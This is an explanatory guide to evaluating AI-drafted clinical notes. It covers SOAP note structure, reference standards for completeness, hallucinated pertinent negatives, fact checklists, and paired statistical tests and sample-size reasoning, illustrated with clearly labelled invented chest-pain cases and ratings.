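# How to evaluate AI-drafted clinical notes for completeness and accuracy

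## What an AI-drafted clinical note is and what it is judged against

A clinical note is a clinician's written record of a meeting with a patient. The next clinician relies on it to learn what the patient reported, what the examination found and what happens next. *Validating Digital Scribes* (Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues, 2026), a review of 16 studies, reports that clinicians spend up to half their working hours on documentation, and companies now sell software that writes a first version for them. An AI-drafted note is one that an AI system writes or pre-fills and a clinician then checks, edits and signs. The draft note is the text the system produced, and the final note is the text the clinician has edited and signed. Studies of draft notes measure the software alone, while studies of final notes also measure how carefully the clinician reviewed the draft.

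Researchers have no agreed way to test the quality of an AI-drafted clinical note. None of the 16 studies that Kerimoğlu and colleagues reviewed used an established, published validation framework. A figure such as "90% complete" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the raters compared the note with.

### The parts of a note

Many notes follow the SOAP format (Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan), which the physician Larry Weed devised about fifty years ago. According to StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference, the Subjective part contains what the patient reports: the reason for the visit, how the complaint developed, past illnesses, family and social history, and a "review of systems", a set of questions about symptoms the patient has not yet mentioned. The Objective part contains vital signs, examination findings and test results. In the Assessment, the clinician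 gives a diagnosis or a differential diagnosis, which lists possible diagnoses from most to least likely. The Plan sets out tests, treatment, referrals and advice.

Both people and software confuse Subjective with Objective. Stomach pain is a symptom and belongs under Subjective, while tenderness when the clinician presses on the abdomen is a sign and belongs under Objective. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, played recordings of four acted visits to six products and found that three of them misfiled information under Objective although no physical examination had taken place. Almost all the general practitioners in *Ambient scribe in general practice* (2026) reported that their software did not summarise the physical exam correctly, so they typed that part themselves. One likely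 reason is that a microphone picks up a finding only if the physician says it aloud.

A rater can check most of the Subjective part against a recording. The Assessment and Plan contain inferences, which a rater can judge only by using medical opinion or a case with a known answer.

### Three ways of drafting

An AI scribe is software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. Speech recognition turns the conversation into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a note. *For the record* (2026), a review covering dentistry and wider healthcare, describes transcription as a matter of fidelity to speech, whereas writing the note takes judgment about what is relevant and what can safely be left out. A scribe can do one step better than the other. In tests by Ha and colleagues, two scribes produced excellent notes from good transcripts, and another produced a good note from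 an excellent transcript.

Other systems question the patient directly, usually by text chat before the visit, and draft from the answers. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a Google system that interviews the patient, withholds medical advice and writes a full SOAP note for a physician to review. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried a related system with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic, where the physician received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (2026) describes a larger trial in China, which randomized 2,138 participants and tested PreA, a chatbot that took histories and wrote referral reports for specialists. The software's questions determine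 what the patient gets to mention, so a fact can be missed before drafting starts.

Hospitals also use AI to condense existing records. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026) evaluated a tool in a Dutch hospital that drafts the summary of a patient's stay. The researchers judged the drafts before any physician had edited them, and 6.8% received low completeness scores. When the source is an existing record, a rater can search its text, but errors can still be subtle. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, one AI summary gave worsening diabetes control as the reason for a dose increase. The dose was actually raised because the patient tolerated the lower one, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done.

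### One visit and three faulty notes

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman sees her physician about chest pain. The physician asks questions like those in the American College of Physicians' *Chest Pain* guide, and the patient supplies 20 facts in total.

| Topic | Facts stated in the visit |
|---|---|
| The pain (9) | chest pain; began yesterday; pressing; behind the breastbone; spreads to the neck; 6 out of 10; spells of ten minutes; comes on when she climbs stairs; eases with rest |
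| Other symptoms (6) | nausea; no sweating; no shortness of breath; no palpitations; no fever; no heartburn |
| Background (5) | high blood pressure; takes lisinopril for it; smokes ten cigarettes a day; father had a heart attack at 52; no drug allergies |

She has not mentioned that her left calf has been swollen since a long flight last week, because the physician did not ask about her legs and she saw no connection to her chest pain. The swelling raises the possibility that a blood clot has travelled to her lung, which can also cause chest pain.

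A pertinent positive is a symptom or finding that is present and bears on the diagnosis or treatment. The spread to the neck is one. Risk factors also count, so the father's heart attack is another. A pertinent negative is a symptom or finding that the clinician looked for but did not find, and whose absence bears on the diagnosis or treatment. The absence of sweating is an example, because sweating often accompanies a heart attack. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) tells its clinicians to document both kinds for the body system involved in the complaint.

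Which findings are pertinent depends on which diagnoses the clinician is considering. UMass Chan Medical School teaches its students that choosing these findings depends on their knowledge of how disease works. In Loyola University Chicago's exercise *Pertinent Positives and Negatives*, students list at least three possible diagnoses, if they can, and then the findings for and against each. In its chest-pain example, a family history of heart disease supports a problem with the heart's blood supply, relief on leaning forward supports inflammation of the sac around the heart, and an acid taste supports reflux. Two raters considering different diagnoses may well draw up different lists of what the same note should contain.

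Completeness, also called comprehensiveness, is the extent to which a note contains the relevant information. Raters measure it against a reference standard, which is whatever they check the note against. An omission is relevant information that is in the reference standard but missing from the note. Ha and colleagues define an accurate note as one whose information is true and free from errors or hallucinations. A hallucination is a statement that nothing in the source supports.

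A draft can be accurate but badly incomplete. Suppose it reads: "Pressing chest pain since yesterday, 6/10, worse on stairs, eases with rest. High blood pressure, takes lisinopril. Smoker." Every word is correct, but the draft omits the spread to the neck, the father's heart attack and all five pertinent negatives. A colleague with only this text could not tell whether anyone had asked about breathlessness.

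Now suppose a draft contains all 20 facts but ends its list of negatives with "denies leg swelling", although nobody asked the patient about it. A language model would probably add the phrase because it is common in chest-pain notes. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports similar errors, in which the software inserted plausible symptoms or diagnoses that had never come up. An invented denial is worse than an omission because it gives a physician who might otherwise have asked about the patient's legs little reason to do so. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* separates a "strong no", where the evidence for absence is good, from a "weak no", where perhaps nobody looked. The invented denial presents a weak no as a strong one. It is also false for this patient, but it would be a hallucination even if both her legs were normal, because nothing in the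 conversation supports it.

A third kind of failure is burying important facts among unimportant ones. The draft has all 20 facts and invents nothing, but it runs to 700 words and puts the father's heart attack in the fifth paragraph, after the parking, a daughter's wedding and an old knee injury. StatPearls warns that notes full of data that are not useful burden busy clinicians. Many rating instruments (fixed sets of items and scoring rules) therefore include a separate item for conciseness, though raters do not always give it the same score. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* (2026) found, in a small sample, that psychologists scored AI-drafted notes lower for succinctness than physicians did, possibly because the two professions want different amounts of narrative detail.

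### Complete compared with what?

If a note is judged against what was said in the visit, the draft with all 20 facts and nothing invented is complete. This is the natural standard for an AI scribe, which shouldn't be marked down for a question the physician never asked. In their rating instrument, Vedadi and colleagues tell raters to score completeness "irrespective of omissions in the dialogue".

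The same draft fails when judged against what the patient would have said if asked, because it omits the swollen calf. This test requires knowing the rest of the patient's story, so researchers usually have an actor play a written case. In the study by Vedadi and colleagues, each case came with ten "red flag" symptoms that the interviewer ought to cover. The AI covered 64.2% of them on average, and two groups of clinicians working under the same restrictions covered 40.0% and 51.7%. A note could therefore be a complete and accurate record of one of the AI's interviews even though several red flags never came up. When a system conducts its own interview, scoring its note only against the transcript doesn't measure how well it questioned the patient.

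A draft can also be judged against what a good clinician would record, a standard that takes expert opinion to set. *What is important to the GP in recognizing acute appendicitis in children* had a panel agree on the features worth documenting, and the resulting list was too long for routine use. The same paper notes that clinicians are more likely to record positive findings than negative ones, so a missing entry does not prove that nobody checked. A good clinician would leave out the wedding but would want an entry about the legs. If the physician never asked about them, an accurate draft can at most flag the question as open.

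An expert list can also be circular. In *Effect of pre-visit computer-assisted history-taking with a structured copy-ready summary*, Roemer, Wilhelmi and colleagues (2026) gave 22 patients a fixed electronic questionnaire before their visit (ordinary software, with no AI interviewer) and compared their final notes with those of 21 patients under usual care. Median completeness was 100% with the questionnaire and 46.9% under usual care. But the completeness checklist consisted of the items that the questionnaire covered, and all 22 notes contained the software's summary, copied largely verbatim. The result shows that physicians pasted the text in, but the checklist could not test whether the notes held everything else that mattered.

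Many researchers avoid the choice by using a clinician's own note as the reference standard. Ten of the 16 studies in the review by Kerimoğlu and colleagues compared automatic summaries with clinician-written ones. This is convenient, but *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (2026) points to a persistent gap between what patients report and what physicians document. If a patient mentions their father's heart attack and the physician forgets to write it down, an AI draft that includes it looks as though it has added something.

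### Ways of scoring

The quickest method is to give the note an overall rating on a scale. Ha and colleagues rated notes from 1 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on seven items, including accuracy, comprehensiveness and conciseness, and averaged the scores. The nine-item PDQI-9 is a widely used instrument of the same type. Such ratings reflect a general impression of the note, including its readability, but don't identify specific errors. One of the six scribes consistently left out new social history that was directly relevant to the illness, yet its notes were still rated "good" overall.

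In section-by-section rating, raters judge how acceptable each part of the note is. Vedadi and colleagues did this with a modified version of the QNOTE instrument. The ratings show which section is weak but not which fact is missing, and averaging them gives a two-line Plan as much weight as a page of history.

Checklists of facts are more laborious. In the version that Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022), in *Consultation Checklists*, proposed, one clinician listens to the recording, lists every fact in it and marks each as critical, non-critical or irrelevant. Other clinicians then go through the list and mark which facts are present in the note, and go through the note and mark which statements are correct. Two numbers follow:

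- Recall = checklist facts present in the note ÷ all facts on the checklist
- Precision = correct statements in the note ÷ all statements in the note

Recall measures completeness and precision measures accuracy. Suppose a draft note for the chest-pain visit contains 18 statements. Sixteen of them each match a different checklist fact, and the other two are "denies leg swelling" and "denies cough", which nobody discussed. The draft includes 16 of the 20 checklist facts, so recall is 80%. Of its 18 statements, 16 match the checklist, so precision is 89%.

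Those figures give every fact equal weight. Suppose the clinician marked 12 of the 20 facts as critical. The draft omits three of these (the father's heart attack, the absence of sweating and the absence of breathlessness), so its recall of critical facts is 9/12, or 75%. The fourth missing fact, the pain score, is not critical. A draft that omitted four non-critical facts instead would also have an overall recall of 80%, but its recall of critical facts would be 100%.

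The main advantage of checklists is that raters agree more. Savkov and colleagues had three clinicians rate 20 notes and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.74 on whether a fact was present, 0.67 on whether a statement was correct, and only 0.52 on how important each statement was. For counts of missing items, it was 0.97, compared with 0.37 in an earlier study whose raters had only the recording, although the two studies used different notes and raters.

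Checklists also take a long time to write. One for a ten-minute consultation had 56 items on average and took about an hour. Clinicians can also disagree about what belongs on the list. When two clinicians each listed the facts in the same ten consultations, 94% of the first clinician's items appeared in the second's lists, but only 78% of the second's appeared in the first's. A checklist also catches specific omissions and inventions but not poor writing. The 700-word draft would score 100% on recall and, if the checklist includes the wedding and the knee, 100% on precision.

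Raters can instead count errors and grade each by the harm it might do. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* took this approach and found hallucinations less common than omissions. Normal findings, which include many pertinent negatives, were among the details most often omitted. Severity grades reveal the rare dangerous statement that an average would hide. The method misses any error the rater doesn't notice, and a raw count penalises long notes because they have more room for errors.

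A simpler method is head-to-head comparison, in which a rater reads two notes on the same visit and picks the better one. Savkov and colleagues cite evidence that ranking can be more consistent than rating scales, though it becomes unwieldy with many systems to compare. A comparison can also register small differences that a three-point scale would miss. But it doesn't reveal faults the two notes share, because the rater still picks one as better even if both omit the spread to the neck.

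Software can also score notes, most simply by counting the words a note shares with a reference text. Seven of the 16 studies in the review by Kerimoğlu and colleagues used ROUGE, a measure of this type. Such measures can miss contradictions, because "leg swelling" and "no leg swelling" share most of their words.

### Blinded raters and paired notes

A rater who knows that software wrote a note may judge it more harshly or more leniently than a colleague's. Researchers therefore use blinded raters, who do not know who or what wrote the text. Brodeur and colleagues had three blinded clinicians rate the AI's and the physicians' diagnoses and plans in random order. Blinding is hard to maintain when AI drafts have a recognisable length or layout. Roemer and colleagues' single reviewer did not know which patients had filled in the questionnaire, but all 22 of those patients' notes contained text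 from the software's templates, so the reviewer could probably guess.

The other precaution is to account for differences between patients, because a patient with one complaint and a good memory is easier to document clearly than one with six complaints and a poor memory, whoever writes the note. Roemer and colleagues compared groups made up of different patients, and median completeness under usual care ranged from 10% in orthopedics to 75% in rheumatology. The usual-care group had a larger share of orthopedic patients (33% against 23%), which probably widened the overall gap somewhat, although a large gap remained within every specialty.

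A paired design removes the problem by comparing two notes about the same patient or visit, so differences between patients cancel out. Vedadi and colleagues came close to this design by having each actor play the same case three times, once for the AI and once for each of two groups of clinicians, though an actor's answers can still vary with the questions. The unit of analysis, or one independent observation, is the patient or visit. Ten patients with two notes each give ten comparisons, however many raters score the notes, and the statistical test has to treat each patient's two notes as a pair.

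## A worked example: ten simulated patients with two notes each

The study and ratings in this example are invented. Ten actors each play a different patient from a written case. One clinician sees all ten and produces two notes on each: a pre-filled note, which is an AI system's draft that the clinician edits and signs, and an unaided note, which the clinician writes from scratch. Two other clinicians, blinded to which note is which, rate every note for comprehensiveness from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

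| Patient | Pre-filled note (rater A, rater B) | Unaided note (rater A, rater B) | Difference between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | +1 |
| 2 | 4, 4 | 3, 4 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 4, 3 | 2, 2 | +1.5 |
| 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | +0.5 |
| 6 | 5, 4 | 4, 3 | +1 |
| 7 | 3, 4 | 4, 4 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 5, 4 | 3, 2 | +2 |
| 9 | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | +0.5 |
| 10 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 | +1 |

The pre-filled notes averaged 3.65 and the unaided notes 2.90. The pre-filled note scored higher for eight patients and lower for one, and patient 4's notes tied. A different set of ten patients would have produced different numbers, so the researchers need to know how much of this pattern could be due to chance.

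### The average difference and its interval

The ten differences add up to 7.5, so the mean difference is 0.75 points. Their standard deviation, which measures how widely they scatter around the mean, is 0.72. Dividing this by the square root of the number of patients gives the standard error, 0.72 ÷ √10 = 0.23, which estimates how much the mean would vary from one set of ten patients to another.

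A 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. For ten pairs, the multiple is 2.26, from the t distribution, and the interval runs from about 0.24 to 1.26. If the researchers repeated the study many times with new patients, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true average difference. The data are therefore compatible with both a trivial benefit of about a quarter of a point and a large one of about 1.25 points.

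The paired t test uses the same mean and standard error. The mean is 3.3 standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.009. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the two kinds of note scored the same on average. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting standard errors for tests of language models, and uses intervals that extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. That multiple is fine for the hundreds or thousands of questions in a typical AI benchmark, but with ten patients it would give an interval of 0.31 to 1.19, which is too narrow. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing AI models, researchers have largely treated a model's score as an exact measurement and reported it without an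 error bar.

The t test and its interval assume that the patients are independent and that the differences are roughly normally distributed (bell-shaped). Ten values are too few to check the shape properly. UCLA's *power analysis for paired sample t test* warns that with skewed data a small sample may have less chance of detecting a difference than the standard calculation indicates, and that a t test might not be a good idea on a small sample.

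Miller also assumes that the questions in a test are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Here, that population is all the cases the researchers might have written. If they wrote ten textbook presentations of chest pain, even a narrow interval gives no information about patients with four vague complaints and a poor memory.

### Why pairing helps

Scores varied a good deal from patient to patient: patient 4's notes both averaged 4.5, while patient 9's averaged 2 and 1.5. A formula shows how much of that variation the paired differences remove:

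Var(d) = s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂

Var(d) is the variance of the differences (the square of their standard deviation), s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, and r is the correlation between them. In the example, s₁ is 0.85 for the pre-filled notes, s₂ is 0.97 for the unaided notes, and r is 0.70. The two variances add up to 1.66. Subtracting the last term, 1.14, leaves 0.51, less than a third of that sum.

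An analyst who ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from 20 different patients would keep the full 1.66. The mean difference would still be 0.75, but the interval would run from about −0.11 to 1.61 and the p-value would be about 0.08, so the result would no longer be significant.

Pairing helps most when r is high, meaning both notes tend to score well for the same patients. At r = 0 the last term vanishes and pairing doesn't help, while a negative r would make the differences more variable than if the notes came from unrelated patients. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated AI models answering the same questions, and calls paired analysis a "free" reduction in variance. Scores for two notes about the same patient should usually correlate too, since a rambling history makes both notes harder to write.

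### The sign test and the Wilcoxon test

A rating of 4 isn't twice a rating of 2, and nobody knows whether the ratings would follow a normal distribution in a larger sample. Researchers with small sets of ratings therefore often use tests that don't assume one.

The sign test uses only the direction of each difference, so patient 4, whose two notes tied, is excluded. If the two kinds of note were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the better one for each of the nine remaining patients, as in nine tosses of a fair coin. There are 2⁹ = 512 equally likely outcomes. In one outcome, the pre-filled note is better for all nine patients, and in nine outcomes, it is better for exactly eight. Ten outcomes are therefore at least as favourable to the pre-filled note as the observed result, and another ten are equally lopsided in the other direction. The two-sided p-value is 20/512, or 0.039.

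The sign test has the advantage of assuming only that the patients are independent, as *Nonparametric tests* (Krzywinski and Altman, 2014) explains. However, it has low sensitivity because it counts a gain of two points the same as a gain of half a point. In the paper's example, the same six measurements give p = 0.04 with a t test and p = 0.22 with a sign test.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the relative size of the differences. The analyst drops the zero difference and ranks the other nine from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs for now. Differences of the same size each get the average of the ranks they would occupy.

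| Size of difference | Patients | Positions filled | Rank for each patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 5, 7, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1, 6, 10 | 5, 6, 7 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

Each rank now takes the sign of its difference. Only patient 7's difference was negative, so the negative ranks add up to 2.5. The positive ranks are three of 2.5, three of 6, one 8 and one 9, which add up to 42.5. BMJ's *Rank score tests*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, recommends checking that all the ranks together add up to n(n + 1)/2. For nine patients that is 45, which matches 2.5 + 42.5.

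To get the exact p-value, the analyst again counts the 512 possible combinations of signs for nine differences. Five of them give a negative rank sum of 2.5 or less. One has no negative differences, and the other four each have a single negative difference, belonging to one of the four patients with rank 2.5. Doubling the five to cover the other direction gives 10/512, so p = 0.0195. This is consistent with Durham University's printed table, *Values for the Wilcoxon signed-rank Test*, in which a rank sum of 2.5 with nine pairs is significant at the 2% level but not at the 1% level.

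According to the BMJ chapter, this test assumes that the differences are independent and come from a symmetrical distribution, and a plot is enough to check the symmetry. The invented differences are perfectly symmetrical around 0.75, which is rare with real ratings. *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* repeats a warning that ranking the differences makes sense only if the steps along the rating scale are equal. For example, patient 3 went from 2 to 3.5 and patient 6 from 3.5 to 4.5. Patient 3 made the larger improvement only if a step near the bottom of the scale is worth about as much as a step near the top. The sign test largely avoids this problem, though averaging the two raters' scores already treats the steps as equal.

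All three tests favor the pre-filled notes, but a small change in one note's ratings would be enough to change the sign test's result. If the raters had given patient 4's pre-filled note half a point less on average, the count would have been eight against two instead of eight against one with a tie. The sign test would then give p = 0.11 and the Wilcoxon test p = 0.03. This is a good reason to choose the test before seeing the ratings. It is also a reason to pay more attention to the interval than to the p-values, which is the BMJ chapter's general advice.

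### A yes-or-no item

Some items are not rated on a scale. Suppose the raters also check whether each note records that the patient had no shortness of breath, a pertinent negative in all ten cases, and they agree on every note.

| | Unaided note records it | Unaided note omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled note records it | 3 | 5 |
| Pre-filled note omits it | 1 | 1 |

Eight of the ten pre-filled notes record the negative, compared with four of the ten unaided notes. The usual test for such data is the McNemar test, which uses only the discordant pairs, meaning the patients whose two notes differ, because notes that agree can't show which kind is better. Four patients' notes agree here and six differ. In five of those six, only the pre-filled note records the negative, and in the other, only the unaided note does.

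The exact version of the test is a sign test, which treats the six discordant pairs as coin tosses. Of the 64 possible outcomes, seven favour the pre-filled notes by at least five to one. Doubling for a two-sided test gives 14/64, or p = 0.22, so the difference between 80% and 40% is not significant. The pre-filled note was better in 83% of the discordant pairs, but the exact 95% interval for that share runs from 36% to nearly 100%.

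The exact test is more cautious than it needs to be, which makes real differences harder to detect. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated how often versions of the test would give a significant result when no difference existed, across 9,595 scenarios. The exact test is supposed to do so at most 5% of the time, but with 10 to 30 pairs it averaged only 0.9%. Fagerland et al. recommend a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. In the example that probability is 6/64, so p falls from 0.22 to 0.125, which is still not significant.

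The choice can matter, though. Fagerland and colleagues reanalysed a study of 21 children tested for a lung problem before and after a transplant, in which the discordant pairs split seven to one. The exact p-value was 0.070 and the mid-p value was 0.039. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 guide to assessing clinical AI, notes that analysts often prefer the mid-p version for small and moderate samples.

### Two raters do not make twenty patients

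Each patient has two raters, so the study contains 20 differences in comprehensiveness, one per rater per patient. The two differences for each patient are related because both raters read the same two notes. If the actor playing patient 8 happened to give an answer that suited the AI system, both raters' scores would reflect it. Analysing the differences as 20 independent observations would therefore give false certainty. In the example, it would shrink the standard error from 0.23 to 0.18, narrow the interval to 0.38 to 1.12 and cut the p-value from 0.009 to about 0.0004.

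Some researchers call this mistake pseudoreplication. *Errors in the implementation, analysis, and reporting of randomization* gives the example of a trial of vitamin E for diabetic nerve damage. The investigators measured nerves in each patient's left and right limbs and treated the two sides as independent.

The simplest remedy is to average the raters' scores for each patient first, as in the table of ratings. The alternative is to keep all 20 differences and calculate a clustered standard error, which allows for the similarity of scores within a patient. Miller's clustered formula gives about 0.22 for these ratings, almost the same as the analysis of ten averages. The correction can be much larger in tests of language models. On one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument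 for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work from the same year which found that typical testing pipelines still report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

A second rater is still worth having, because averaging two ratings reduces the noise in each patient's score, but further raters add little. In the example, disagreement between the raters accounts for about a quarter of the variance of the ten averaged differences, and variation among patients accounts for the rest. Even an unlimited number of raters would reduce the standard error only from 0.23 to about 0.20, whereas increasing the number of patients to 20 with the same two raters would reduce it to about 0.16.

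The same issue applies to the clinician. One person wrote all 20 notes, so the study has ten patients but only one note-writer. A clinician who writes sparse notes unaided could gain a lot from a pre-filled draft, while a more thorough colleague may gain nothing. Recruiting more patients for the same clinician wouldn't show how the benefit varies between clinicians.

### How many patients are enough?

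Very small studies can't reach significance with the sign or Wilcoxon test, whatever the ratings. The most extreme result is that the same type of note is rated higher for every patient. With n patients and no ties between their notes, the probability of this happening by chance, in either direction, is 2/2ⁿ.

| Patients whose notes differ | Smallest possible two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 |
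| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.008 |

So with five patients, the Wilcoxon test can never give p below 0.05, even if the pre-filled note is far better every time. The software company GraphPad states in *Why can't the Wilcoxon matched pair test ever report a P value* that the test has zero power with five or fewer pairs. A t test can produce a small p-value from five patients, but only by assuming a normal distribution, which five values can't confirm. The statistician Martin Bland, in *Parametric or non-parametric methods?*, nevertheless rejects the common advice to use rank tests for fewer than six observations, and argues that if someone must test so few, only methods based on the normal distribution will work.

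Being able to reach significance is a low bar. Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For paired ratings, it depends on the true mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Miller gives a sample-size formula which, in its simplest form, is:

Number of pairs ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (mean difference ÷ standard deviation of the differences)²

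The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a difference of half a standard deviation, the formula gives about 31 pairs. A correction for small samples raises this to 34, the figure in *Tables of Sample Size for Paired Difference*. The same tables give 10 pairs for a difference of one standard deviation and 199 for a fifth of one.

If the standard deviation of the differences is really about 0.72, as in the example, ten patients give 80% power to detect a true benefit of about 0.72 points. If the true benefit is half that, 0.36 points, the power is about 29%, so roughly seven out of ten such studies would miss it. The others would overestimate it, because with ten patients and that standard deviation, only a mean difference above 0.51 is significant, which is already over 40% above the true benefit. Readers who see only the significant results of small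 studies will therefore tend to overestimate the benefit.

Two separate groups would need many more patients. Another chapter of the BMJ textbook calculates that a trial with separate groups needs 64 patients in each to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. If the scores of the two notes on a patient have a correlation of 0.5, their differences have the same standard deviation as the scores themselves, so the 34 patients needed with two notes each can be compared directly with the 128 needed with one.

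Yes-or-no items usually need more patients than ratings do, because each patient provides less information. Fagerland and colleagues found that, for a true gap of 25 percentage points, the mid-p test needed 43 pairs on average to reach 80% power, and the exact test needed 49. They warn against planning a study from these averages, since the number of pairs needed depends heavily on how common the item is and how often the two notes agree.

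### Four outcomes, four chances

Suppose the raters scored comprehensiveness, pertinent positives, pertinent negatives and accuracy. Even if there were no true differences, each of the four tests would have a 5% chance of a false positive, and the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 20%.

The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons (*Etymologia*, 2015). With four outcomes, the threshold becomes 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125. The comprehensiveness result is then no longer significant on the sign test (p = 0.039) or the Wilcoxon test (p = 0.0195). It is still significant on the paired t test (p = 0.009), and the matching 98.75% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 1.46. Whether the study found a benefit would depend on which test the researchers picked, which is a problem if they didn't pick it beforehand.

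A stricter threshold also raises the minimum number of patients needed for a significant result. If seven patients' notes differ and the pre-filled note is better every time, p = 0.016, which is too high when there are four outcomes. A sign or Wilcoxon test then needs at least eight patients whose notes differ, all favouring the same kind of note. Krzywinski and Altman point out that a correction can rule out significance in this way before anyone collects data.

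Many statisticians consider Bonferroni too conservative, and it is especially conservative when outcomes are correlated, as they are here. A note that lacks the pertinent negatives will also tend to score lower for comprehensiveness, so the four tests are not independent. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board* describes a less strict alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

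The same article recommends naming a single primary outcome in the protocol. If the invented protocol had named comprehensiveness and the Wilcoxon test, p = 0.0195 would count as significant, and the other three outcomes would be secondary. Choosing comprehensiveness afterwards because it came out best would defeat the purpose, which is to fix the choice before seeing the results. A reader can rule this out only if the researchers published the protocol before the study began.

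### No serious errors in ten notes

Suppose the raters also look for serious errors, such as a made-up statement that the patient denied leg swelling, and find none in the ten pre-filled notes. The observed rate is 0%, but the true rate could be much higher. If 10% of such notes contained a serious error, a sample of ten would have none about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35).

The upper limit is the true rate of serious errors at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. If the rate is q, the probability of no serious errors in ten notes is (1 − q)¹⁰, which equals 5% when q is about 26%. Ten clean notes are therefore compatible with a serious error in one of every four notes. The 26% figure is a one-sided 95% limit. The upper end of an exact two-sided 95% interval, which allows only 2.5% in each tail, is about 31%.

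The rule of three is a well-known shortcut that puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of patients. For ten notes it gives 30% instead of 26%, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* reserves it for samples of more than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* favours a simple formula that also works for confidence levels other than 95%. Either method requires about 300 notes with no serious errors to show that such errors affect fewer than 1% of notes.

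The calculation also assumes that the raters would have noticed any error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. Raters who see only the notes, without a recording or the actor's script, can't tell whether the patient actually denied a symptom or the denial was invented, so a count of zero errors from them would be very weak evidence that the notes are accurate.

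### Why a non-significant result does not show equivalence

Suppose the pre-filled notes scored 0.1 points lower for accuracy on average, the differences had a standard deviation of 0.7, and p was 0.66. This result would not show that the AI draft had no effect on accuracy.

The data don't support that. The 95% interval runs from −0.6 to +0.4, so the pre-filled notes could be more than half a point worse. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that a conventional p-value can only provide evidence against the hypothesis of no difference, never for it. The mistake is easy to make in a small study, because almost any difference will be non-significant if there are few enough patients. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, found the same flaw in large replication projects that counted two non-significant results as a successful replication.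 They point out that researchers can almost always achieve such a "success" if their samples are small enough.

This error has a long history in medicine. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, the authors claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was non-significant.

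A non-inferiority analysis tests whether the pre-filled notes are at most slightly worse. Before the study, the researchers choose a margin, the largest loss of accuracy they would accept. As *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* explains, they can claim non-inferiority only if the confidence interval excludes a loss as large as the margin.

With a margin of 0.5 points, non-inferiority requires the whole interval to lie above −0.5. The interval from the ten patients runs from −0.6 to +0.4, so the result is inconclusive. If 40 patients had produced the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would run from about −0.32 to +0.12, and the researchers could claim non-inferiority. The p-value for a difference would still be well above 0.05.

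Equivalence is a stronger claim because it also rules out the pre-filled notes being better by more than the margin. The interval must therefore lie entirely between −0.5 and +0.5. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to these designs, notes that equivalence trials typically use a 90% interval, which is narrower. With ten patients, it would run from −0.51 to +0.31, narrowly failing to show equivalence.

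Choosing the margin requires clinical judgment, and *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* says researchers should specify and justify it in advance. Almost any system will pass if the margin is generous. A small loss may be acceptable if, for instance, pre-filling saves the clinician ten minutes a visit. But for clinical notes, a margin on an average rating seems inadequate by itself. A mean loss of 0.1 points could come from ten trivial slips, or from one note that lost a full point for a dangerous error while the other nine matched. A separate limit on serious errors would cover the second case, but testing it would require far more than 40 patients.

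### When one clinician writes both notes

All of these calculations use the ratings without adjustment. But in the invented study, the same clinician wrote both notes on each patient, so the second may have benefited from the practice of writing the first.

Suppose the clinician always wrote the unaided note first, and that writing about a patient a second time adds 0.4 points whatever the method. The AI draft would then account for only 0.35 points of the 0.75-point difference. Neither the interval nor any of the tests would show this bias, because it is the same for every patient.

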